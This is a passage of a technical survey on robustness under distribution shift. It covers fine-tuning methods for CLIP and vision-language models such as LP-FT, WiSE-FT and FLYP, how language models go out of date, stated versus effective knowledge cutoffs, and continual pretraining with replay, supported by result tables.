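L_ood is the mean squared error on the shifted inputs, and σ_min(Σ) measures how much those inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ_max compares the directions that the features use with those absent from the training data, and w\* contains the weights of the true function. The two most important quantities are φ, the distance of the initial head from the correct one, and ε, the error of the pretrained features. The bound guarantees some error under shift when the features are good but the initial head is far from the correct one. If the features are poor, the right-hand side can fall below zero, which makes the bound uninformative.

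Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so if they are slightly wrong for the task, no linear head can fit the training data perfectly. Fine-tuning can correct the features. The theory predicts that fine-tuning will do better than linear probing on data similar to the training data, but worse under large shifts.

### Training the head first

The proposed remedy, LP-FT, is linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In the small case, where the features are perfect, probing brings the error to zero, so the gradient is also zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. With imperfect features some error remains, but correcting it should take much smaller changes. Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT avoids the damage, but their proof covers only perfect features.

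They tested the three methods on ten shifts, using CLIP and several other pretrained models. Average accuracies are in percent:

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The difference was largest for models tuned on sketches and tested on photos, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5%, linear probing 79.7% and LP-FT 80.7%. Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two shifted tests, ImageNetV2 and a similarly rebuilt version of CIFAR-10. In both, the new images closely resemble the old ones.

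Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. They then measured how far each image's features moved during training on a set of animal photos. Full fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on familiar images and 0.0167 on shifted ones, while LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. The difference between full fine-tuning and LP-FT supports the theory better than the difference between familiar and shifted images. In the linear model, features in unfamiliar directions do not move at all, but in the real network the features of shifted images moved almost as far as those of familiar images.

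*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) adds a second reason why LP-FT preserves features. Probing makes the head's predictions more accurate but also makes its weights larger, and both effects reduce how much the features change during fine-tuning.

A random head can't fully explain the loss of robustness in CLIP, which comes with a usable head made from its caption embeddings. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from that head and still lost almost 5 points under shift. However, the caption head is only moderately accurate on ImageNet, so fine-tuning still has plenty of error to correct, which can change the features.

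Linear probing isn't always the safer choice either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of tuning a model on one style of image and testing it on others. Linear probing had the lowest robustness to the new styles, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had found that full fine-tuning can do better when the pretrained features are weaker, so the ranking may depend on how well those features suit the task.

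### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a method that changes nothing about the training. Let θ₀ be the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ the weights after ordinary fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, uses

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

with α between 0 and 1. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either of the originals, and trying another α requires no new training.

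At α = 0.5, the fully tuned model from the first table improved from 86.2% to 86.8% on ImageNet and from 68.6% to 76.9% under shift, beating the zero-shot model on both measures. On ImageNet-A it scored 79.9%, compared with 77.7% before tuning and 65.4% after tuning but before averaging. Averaging also made the choice of learning rate matter much less.

The reason this works is clearest when fine-tuning changes only the output layer. The class scores are then a linear function of the weights, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a painting of a dog a score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf", while the tuned model gives it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the averaged model predicts "dog", in agreement with the more confident zero-shot model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted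 images and the tuned model on ImageNet, so the averaged model usually agrees with whichever is more reliable on that kind of image.

The average can even be right when both models are wrong. Suppose one model scores an image of a dog as 2 for dog, 3 for wolf and 0 for fox, and the other scores it as 2, 0 and 3. The averages are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so dog scores highest. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that WiSE-FT corrects a large fraction of the shifted images that both models misclassify. It attributes this to the two models relying on different spurious features, so that combining them weakens each feature's influence.

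These arguments don't directly apply to a whole network, because its output is not linear in its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts normally gives accuracy no better than chance. But fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model, and accuracy seems to stay high all along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed this on ImageNet and all five shifted tests, but did not establish why it happens.

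A linear analysis by Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, gives a partial answer. They keep CLIP's text network fixed and treat its image network as a matrix W, which starts at W₀. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning then ends at

W_FT = W₀(I − P) + W\*

where I is the identity matrix, P projects onto the directions that the tuning images cover, and W\* is the solution to the new task. The pretrained weights survive in the other directions and disappear within the covered ones. Substituting this into the WiSE-FT formula gives

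(1 − α)W₀ + αW_FT = W₀(I − αP) + αW\*

so averaging restores a share 1 − α of the pretrained weights exactly where tuning had erased them. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues derive a solution of the same form for self-distillation, a training method that penalizes the model when its features for the tuning images move away from the pretrained ones.

Averaging helps less when the zero-shot model performs poorly. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) finds that WiSE-FT improves every tuning method tested on a mix of photos and sketches, but none on photos from wildlife cameras, where zero-shot CLIP is poor. Wortsman and colleagues had gained 6.2 points on wildlife photos with a large CLIP model, so averaging can sometimes help even when the zero-shot model is weak.

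### Keeping the original objective

The third method, FLYP, fine-tunes CLIP with its original contrastive loss. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces this loss with cross-entropy over a fixed list of classes, and usually updates only the image network. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, instead turn each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and continue training both networks.

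They compared it with the others on CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller model than the one in the first table. The shifted figures are averages over the same five tests. For the last two columns, they averaged each tuned model with the zero-shot one, using the α that worked best on held-out ImageNet photos.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted | ImageNet, averaged | Shifted, averaged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 58.7 | – | – |
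| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 58.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 82.5 | 61.3 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 82.1 | 61.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 63.2 |

FLYP was more accurate than LP-FT on ImageNet with or without averaging, but it was more robust only with averaging. Full fine-tuning again started from CLIP's caption head, and LP-FT still beat it by 5.7 points under shift.

Ordinary full fine-tuning did not reduce robustness on two specialized tasks where CLIP had little ability to lose. On photos from new wildlife cameras, the score rose from 11.0 zero-shot to 35.0 with full fine-tuning and 35.6 with FLYP. On satellite images from new years, accuracy in the worst-performing region rose from 18.7% zero-shot to 39.2% with full fine-tuning and 41.3% with FLYP.

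Goyal and colleagues could not fully explain FLYP's success. Replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy while still updating both networks lowered accuracy, and so did keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text network. Varying the captions made no difference. If a batch contains two photos of dogs, the contrastive loss pushes each photo away from the other's caption, even though that caption is correct. Fixing this apparent flaw made the model 1.3% worse at detecting tumors in tissue images. Goyal and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning works best when it matches pretraining exactly, including its flaws.

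### Newer tests on CLIP models

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues retested several methods on the same size of CLIP model, running each three times. Their own method, TRACER, trains the model to match a "teacher" whose weights are a weighted average of every version of the model so far, starting with the pretrained one. CaRot, a 2024 method, combines FLYP's loss with a different moving average. The figures for shifted data omit ObjectNet.

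| Method | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 59.4 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 60.6 |
| CaRot | 83.2 | 64.0 |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 |

LP-FT only preserves the zero-shot model's accuracy under shift, and FLYP improves on it by about a point. This comparison omits WiSE-FT, but *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists WiSE-FT's original results for this model as 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% under shift. The runs are not strictly comparable, but WiSE-FT, a simple averaging method from 2021, seems to come within about a point of the newest method under shift.

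Full fine-tuning reduced robustness less in a CLIP model that divides images into coarser patches. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that the model's average accuracy under shift fell only from 57.4% to 56.6%. WiSE-FT reached 58.1%, but its ImageNet accuracy was 4.7 points lower than with full fine-tuning. FLYP fell to 55.3% under shift.

Tuning on a small dataset can cause much larger losses. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tuned models on one ImageNet variant, such as sketches or cartoons, and tested them on seven others. A CLIP model pretrained on 2 billion LAION pairs and then trained on ImageNet lost 38.1 points on average, while a model pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3. LP-FT reduced the CLIP model's loss only to 37.1 points, and WiSE-FT reduced it to 21.6. When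 they tuned CLIP without the ImageNet stage, it lost 36.6 points with FLYP and 37.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, lost 25.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 7.3 with WiSE-FT.

Most of this collapse came from the training settings. With a different optimizer and a much lower learning rate, the loss shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8. Even then, the two models pretrained on the largest web collections ended up less robust than models of the same design pretrained on smaller datasets. A developer with only a few thousand images should probably lower the learning rate before trying more elaborate fixes.

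### Visual question answering

All these tests involve classifying images. A generative vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates an answer. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same methods help this kind of model. They fine-tuned PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photos. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

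Six of the nine shifted tests are fairly close to VQAv2, with changes such as rephrased questions or objects removed from the photos. The other three use new kinds of images and questions, such as pictures taken by blind people or questions about text in the image. Scores are in percent.

| Method | VQAv2 | Six nearer tests | Three further tests | All nine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
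| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 | 62.6 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 | 59.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 | 53.5 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 | 62.2 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 | 63.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores on every shifted test, while the two best-known remedies lowered them. Huang and colleagues offer two reasons. First, the untuned model is so much weaker that averaging with it mostly brings back its errors. Second, fine-tuning a generative model keeps the pretraining objective and the existing output layer, so there is no randomly initialized head to distort the features. In this respect, ordinary fine-tuning already resembles FLYP.

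Part of the improvement may have little to do with robustness. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored only 3.3% on VQAv2 before fine-tuning. The scoring compares each answer with short answers from people, so a model that writes in full sentences could fail even when it is right. Learning the expected format would then raise scores on every test. Some of the nearer tests also involved little shift for the tuned PaliGemma. It scored 86.2% on one designed to break the usual link between question types and answers, almost the same as on VQAv2.

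FTP and SPD did better because they limit how far the weights move during training. Both use the step

θ̃ = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ)

which leaves a layer alone if it is within a distance γ of its starting weights θ₀, and otherwise pulls it back to that distance. FTP learns a limit for each layer, while SPD restrains only layers whose latest update conflicts with their progress so far. SPD's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was just 0.9 points across the nine tests. It grew to 4.1 points when Huang and colleagues trained all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of the data, which suggests that LoRA had already prevented some of the damage.

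Generative models can still lose robustness when fine-tuned. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) tuned Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on questions that test whether its answers are consistent. On a visual test from a different source, fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the score from 64.4% to 57.7%, while reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 80.2%. On the original kind of question, reinforcement learning came within 3 points of fine-tuning on correct answers.

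Robustness after fine-tuning also depends on the base model. *VisGym* (2026) fine-tuned two generations of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, in the same way on visual tasks such as mazes and picture puzzles. When tested on harder versions, with larger mazes or more puzzle pieces, the newer model coped better.

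## How language models go out of date

Fine-tuning can make a model less robust by changing its weights, but a model can also get worse while its weights stay the same, because people keep writing about new events in new words. This distribution shift over time is called temporal shift. Until about 2021, researchers usually hid it by splitting text at random into training and test documents, so that both covered the same years. In practice, people use a model only after its training has ended.

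### Testing on later text

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) split two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts by date. For each collection, they trained one model on documents up to September 2017 and a control model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They then tested how well both models predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019.

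The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test text, 2018–2019 | Control model | Model trained to 2017 | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

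Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger increases to the recent growth of those two collections. In the larger news collection, 35% of the control model's training documents came from the test period, compared with 6% for WMT.

Perplexity also rises in months with longer documents, so the researchers tracked the gap between the two models month by month. The gap widened over the two years in all three collections, and it kept growing when they moved the training period back as far as 2012. German news showed the same pattern.

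The larger model did not go out of date more slowly. Going from 287 million to 448 million parameters lowered perplexity by 5.5%, but the gap to the control model grew at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model with recent data performed better than the larger one without it. Both models are tiny by current standards and the comparison covers a narrow range of sizes, but a larger model still needs newer data to learn newer facts.

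Perplexity rose fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were frequent in the test documents but absent or much rarer in the training data, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, about five times its overall perplexity.

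The model predicted the word much better once it had appeared in the document, but only if that first occurrence was still in the model's context. Perplexity was 695 at the first occurrence. At the second, it was 76 if the first was still in context and above 2,700 if it was not.

### Changed facts and changed topics

Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether these losses affect answers to questions. They trained models on news up to different years and asked them who held various government posts in 2019. Models whose training data ended earlier were substantially less accurate. But when the questions came with a news article that contained the answer, a model trained to the end of 2008 and one trained to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47 on 2009 articles.

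The article test is an example of covariate shift. An article on the Novichok poisoning has an unfamiliar topic and vocabulary, but the correct answer to "Who was poisoned?" still comes from the text. New styles of writing are usually covariate shift too.

Concept shift occurs when the correct answer to a question changes but its wording stays the same. For example, the answer to "Who is the prime minister of New Zealand?" changed in late 2017, when Jacinda Ardern took office. Adding a date to the question removes the ambiguity, since the answer for a particular day never changes, but a model trained too early still lacks the fact.

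A model may also have learned the new fact and still give the old one. Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025 merged some local units into others, so many addresses are now out of date. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on such places. Without a date in the prompt, 12 models gave only the old answer in 89–100% of cases. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 6–70% of cases. When the prompt gave a date after the reform, the range for these four fell to 0–38%.

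Most of the models that knew of the reform would look up to date only if the question named it. One possible reason they default to the old map is that far more text describes it. A similar imbalance affects medicine, where new evidence can overturn a verdict that years of literature supported. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarizes tests in which eight models from the GPT-4o period often gave the outdated verdict.

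### Decay by task

Language models fine-tuned to classify or summarize text go out of date much faster on some tasks than on others. In *Time Waits for No One!*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 for eight tasks, using labeled data from one period at a time. They kept each test period fixed and varied the training period, so that a harder test would not be mistaken for an outdated model.

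Let S(t′→t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. They define

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] · sign(t′ − t)

The bracket compares the model with one trained on the test period itself. The sign makes D negative for older training data and positive for newer data, so a single line can fit both. The temporal degradation score is the slope of that line, averaged over test periods. It is roughly the number of points lost for each year between the training and test periods.

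Performance decayed fastest at predicting a US politician's party from a tweet. On tweets from 2020, a model trained on 2015 tweets scored 48.4, while one trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0, a loss of 29.6 points over five years, or 5.9 per year. On tweets from 2015, the 2020 model scored 45.8 and the 2015 model 91.4, a loss of 9.1 points per year. Across all the periods, the degradation score was 7.7.

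| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---:|
| Politician's party from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summarizing news | 1.38 |
| Main framing of a news article | 0.98 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 0.96 |
| Type of scientific term | 0.67 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 0.26 |

The two tasks on tweets have very different scores, so the source of the text does not determine how quickly a model ages. Party prediction also involves label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the ratio had reversed by 2020. The vocabulary of restaurant reviews changed little, and the words for a bad meal probably correspond to the same star rating from year to year.

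An obvious remedy is to fine-tune on newer labels, which does not change the age of the pretraining data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested whether that age still matters after fine-tuning. They pretrained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 respectively, then fine-tuned each on five of the tasks from Luu and colleagues, using one year of labels at a time.

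A one-year gap between fine-tuning and test data lowered performance by 2.8 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for a one-year gap between pretraining and test data. Fine-tuning on labels from the test year did not remove the smaller loss. At that rate, pretraining data nine years too old would lower performance by almost 4 points. The effect was strongest on news. Models with 20 million parameters showed almost no effect of pretraining age, perhaps because they were too small to use such subtle information.

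Performance fell more steeply on tests from after the pretraining period than on tests from before it, although models pretrained on 2022 text also did worse than models pretrained on earlier text on tests from the Obama years. This pattern can reverse for a particular task and set of labels, as it did on the party task.

### Drift in web text

These experiments covered a few tasks and at most four pretraining dates. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* examines the pretraining text itself, year by year from 2013. It uses three collections, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, which were filtered in different ways from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A trend found in all three is therefore unlikely to be caused by one collection's filter.

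In every collection, documents became longer and easier to compress. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from the 2013 mix almost every year. To track meaning, the researchers used a language model to convert each document into an embedding, then averaged the embeddings for each year. This average also moved steadily away from its 2013 value. Within one collection, it moved about as far as the 2013 averages for DCLM and Nemotron were from each other.

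Some of this drift reflects how the archive is made. The largest yearly changes in topic came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to cover many more websites. AI-written text also became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the trends had begun long before.

To find out whether the drift affects models, the researchers trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection, always on about 8 billion tokens. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

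ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for text from some years being harder to predict. For example, if a 2014 model has a loss of 3.2 on text from 2020 and a 2020 model has a loss of 3.0 on the same text, the excess loss is 0.2.

Excess loss grew smoothly, with no sudden jump, as the gap in years between a model and the text widened. It was larger for older models on newer text than for newer models on older text. Suppose the 2020 model has a loss of 3.1 on text from 2014, and the 2014 model has a loss of 3.0 on the same text. The 2020 model's excess loss is then 0.1. The 2014 model's excess loss on text from 2020 would be larger, although the gap is also six years.

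One likely reason is that old pages stay online. A crawl from 2020 still contains text from 2014, but a crawl from 2014 can't contain text written in 2020. If so, dating text by its crawl also understates how much newly written text has changed. Whatever the cause, developers always face the harder direction, because they have to train on past text to build models for later use.

### Old benchmark scores

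A benchmark usually averages results on questions from many years into one score, which can be a poor guide to how a model will do next year. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* divided 12 dated datasets by year, tested 19 versions of open models on them, and then tried to predict each model's score in the following year.

Forecasting each year's score as the average of all earlier scores gave a mean error of 3.1 percentage points. Repeating the latest year's score reduced the error to 2.0 points, and the forecasting model Chronos-2 reduced it to 1.9. Chronos-2 helped more with monthly scores, where its error was 1.3 points, compared with 1.7 for repeating the last month's score and 2.2 for the average.

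The model with the best average can also be the wrong choice. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average for all 11 target years, but a version of Qwen3-32B that reasons before answering performed best in 10 of them. Qwen's lead had appeared only in later years, and the older results outweighed it in the average.

Scores don't always fall as questions become newer. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on newer papers when matching citations to sources, but better on newer questions about the news. A model's score for a given year depends on both how hard that year's questions are and how familiar the model is with them, so a trend alone doesn't show that the model is going out of date. Comparing the model with one trained on newer data, as Lazaridou and colleagues did, separates the effects of difficulty and familiarity.

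A model that does well on questions published before its training data ended and badly on later ones may have memorized the earlier questions and their answers. But it may have memorized them even if its performance doesn't drop on later questions. *Test of Time* (2025) found that having a language model rephrase the questions could remove the drop, even though the solutions stayed the same.

Longpre and colleagues warn of a related problem when comparing generations of models. A new benchmark may make an older model look weaker than it was in its own time, and an old benchmark may understate a newer model's ability. Part of an apparent difference in skill can therefore come from the time gap between each model and the benchmark.

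### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when a model's knowledge is supposed to end. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the effective cutoff for a source, which is the date of the version of that source that the model fits best. A model with a published cutoff of 2023 might, for example, have learned mainly the 2022 tax rules.

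One study estimated effective cutoffs without access to the training data, using monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. It measured each model's perplexity on the start of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest by month. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity. The minimum is often broad, so it is better read as a range of dates than as a single date.

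For three models trained on the Pile, the method gave March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data. For RedPajama, it gave mid-2019, although the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues searched the open training data and found two causes:

- New crawls contain old text. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data matched versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls rather than the official copy.
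- Filters miss near duplicates. Developers try to remove repeated documents, but two versions of a page may differ only in spacing or citation numbers and both survive. Several old copies can then outweigh one new copy.

Duplicates can also help keep a model current. The Pile's creators deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. Removing the duplicates gave the Pythia model an earlier effective cutoff, because older copies of Wikipedia from the web then had more influence.

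The same model can be more out of date on some facts than on others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly. Some answers were right for about 2023, when the training data ended, while others were years older.

Asking a model for its own cutoff is even less reliable. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, but Anthropic had stated January 2025, and the benchmark detected a change in the model's knowledge at December 2024. A model's training can also cover events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that the stated date may apply only to pretraining, and that user preference data collected later can reveal newer events.

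Some developers now publish two dates for a model, one for the limit of its reliable knowledge and one for the end of its training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives these as February 2025 and July 2025. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests financial knowledge, also measured a boundary of February 2025. Anthropic's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives the July date, so someone who read only that page might expect five more months of reliable knowledge. For Claude Fable 5, both dates are January 2026.

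Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. *FinCutBench* reports that Gemini's stated and measured cutoffs are both March 2026. It found no stated cutoff for four Qwen models and only partial information for DeepSeek V4.1, including a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026. Users of those models have to estimate the cutoff themselves, and an estimate based on financial news may not hold for medicine or tax law.

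## Continuing pretraining on new data

Continual pretraining updates an outdated model by resuming its pretraining on new data instead of starting from scratch. Developers also use it to adapt a model to a specialized field, a new language or a kind of document that was rare in its original training data. In each case, the model may lose some of what it learned before.

### Adapting a model to one field

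Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested in *Don't Stop Pretraining* whether a broadly trained model still benefits from extra pretraining on one field. They started from RoBERTa, which was trained on 160 GB of varied English text, and continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. Each run was a single pass through 2 to 8 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on two classification tasks per field. As a control, they also fine-tuned models whose extra pretraining was on an unrelated field, such as reviews for the biomedical tasks. The table gives F1 scores for five of the eight tasks.

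| Task | RoBERTa | After related text | After unrelated text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Purpose of a citation (computer science) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Chemical–protein relations (biomedicine) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Partisan news articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| Topic of a news article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Extra pretraining helped most on the scientific papers, which shared the least vocabulary with RoBERTa's training data. It lowered RoBERTa's loss on biomedical papers from 1.32 to 0.99. RoBERTa's training data already included news, and extra pretraining slightly raised the model's loss on unseen news articles, from 1.08 to 1.16. The largest differences in the table are also the noisiest, because the citation test has only 139 examples and the partisanship test only 65.

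On five of the eight tasks, training on unrelated text left the model worse than no extra training. Continuing pretraining on the task's own unlabeled training texts took much less compute, helped on every task, and beat training on the larger collections on five.

A general-purpose language model has to learn the new data without forgetting the old, and how well it does this depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. Forgetting is less of a problem for a model with one narrow task. A model that only classifies citations, for example, can forget how people write about films and still do its job.

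### Why a finished model is hard to resume

Developers usually raise the learning rate, or step size, from zero to a maximum, η_max, over a short warm-up, and then lower it along a cosine curve to a minimum, η_min:

η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos πs)

Here s goes from 0 at the end of the warm-up to 1 at the end of training. If the learning rate decays from a maximum of 3 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that, 3 × 10⁻⁵, it is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through the decay. The steps are large at first to make fast progress, then shrink so that the model's parameters can converge.

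Pretraining ends at a low learning rate, suited to small corrections. If the developer resumes at that rate, the model forgets little but may also learn little from the new data. Raising the rate again, known as re-warming, speeds up learning. But the larger steps follow the gradient of the new data alone, and nothing in the loss discourages changes that make the model worse on the old data. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through new training.

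*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien et al., 2024) measured how the learning rate affects learning new data and forgetting old data. Models that stayed at the minimum learning rate forgot the least. Models whose rate rose and then fell again learned the new data best, but forgot much more. Raising the rate to a higher maximum increased both learning and forgetting.

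### Re-warming, re-decaying and replay

Their recipe accepts the higher rate and deals with the forgetting separately:

1. Raise the learning rate to about its earlier maximum over the first 1% of the new training steps.
2. Lower it again along a cosine curve, so that it reaches a tenth of the maximum when the new data run out.
3. Throughout, fill a fixed share of every batch with old training data. This is replay.

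The length of the warm-up made almost no difference after 50 billion tokens, although skipping it caused a temporary jump in the loss.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the recipe on a 405-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English dataset. For a mild shift, they continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English dataset from similar sources. For a stronger shift, they continued training on 200 billion tokens of German web pages. These totals included replayed text, so the German run with 25% replay used 150 billion German tokens and 50 billion Pile tokens.

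Before the second stage, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. The table gives its losses after the German stage.

| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pile, then German without replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| With 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| With 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| With 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| With 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
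| From scratch on both | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 1.39, which took perplexity from about 9 to about 35. Replay at 25% removed 1.23 of that increase and brought perplexity back to about 10, while the loss on German rose by only 0.05. Replay at 1% was enough to remove more than half of that 1.23.

The mild shift caused much less forgetting. Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose by 0.27, from 2.17 to 2.44. With 5% replay, it rose only to 2.23, and the loss on SlimPajama was 2.51 instead of 2.50. For a model with about 10 billion parameters, the loss on the Pile rose slightly less, by 0.23 without replay and by 0.04 with 5% replay.

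Models updated with replay had about the same average losses as models trained from scratch on both collections. In the German case, the update took 200 billion tokens and retraining took 500 billion. In the English case, the update took 300 billion and retraining took 600 billion. The update saves tokens only if the first model already exists.

The order of the data mattered too. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained on SlimPajama one source at a time, so they recommend mixing the sources.

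Re-warming can cause some forgetting. To avoid it, Ibrahim and colleagues propose schedules that hold the learning rate at a constant, fairly high value and lower it only to finish a version for use. The next update then starts from a copy saved before the rate fell. They note that DeepSeek used a similar approach in 2024. DeepSeek trained an intermediate copy of DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens with 30% replay, which greatly improved its coding and preserved most of its ability with ordinary language.

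### Yearly updates to CLIP

Most of these experiments involved one update, and the shift came from a change of source or language. Researchers at Apple built two larger tests in which the data arrive in the order they appeared on the web.

*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) dates 12.7 billion image-caption pairs by the first web crawl that contained them. It groups the pairs, which cover 2014 to 2022, into seven yearly updates. Models are tested on ImageNet, other standard tests, and a retrieval task for each year, in which they match images with their captions. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, did about 8% worse on the 2021–2022 pairs than more recently trained models.

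Every method had the same amount of computation per year, except two comparisons that used more. The table shows results in percent for the middle of three dataset sizes.

| Data used for each update | Relative compute | ImageNet | Retrieval, same year | Retrieval, earlier years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New data only | 1 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 52.6 |
| New data and up to as much old data | 1 | 47.7 | 58.2 | 60.9 |
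| All data so far | 1 | 48.9 | 57.3 | 62.1 |
| All data so far, trained longer | 1.5 | 53.0 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| All data so far, from scratch every year | 4 | 53.6 | 58.6 | 64.3 |

Training only on new data kept the model current but left it almost 12 points below retraining on earlier years. Including a limited amount of old data recovered most of that loss. Replaying all the old data and training somewhat longer came within about a point of retraining on each measure, with 2.7 times less computation.

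Garg and colleagues also tried averaging the weights of successive models, much as WiSE-FT does after fine-tuning. Without replay, averaging raised retrieval performance on data from earlier years from 52.6% to 55.2%, well below the result from replaying old data.

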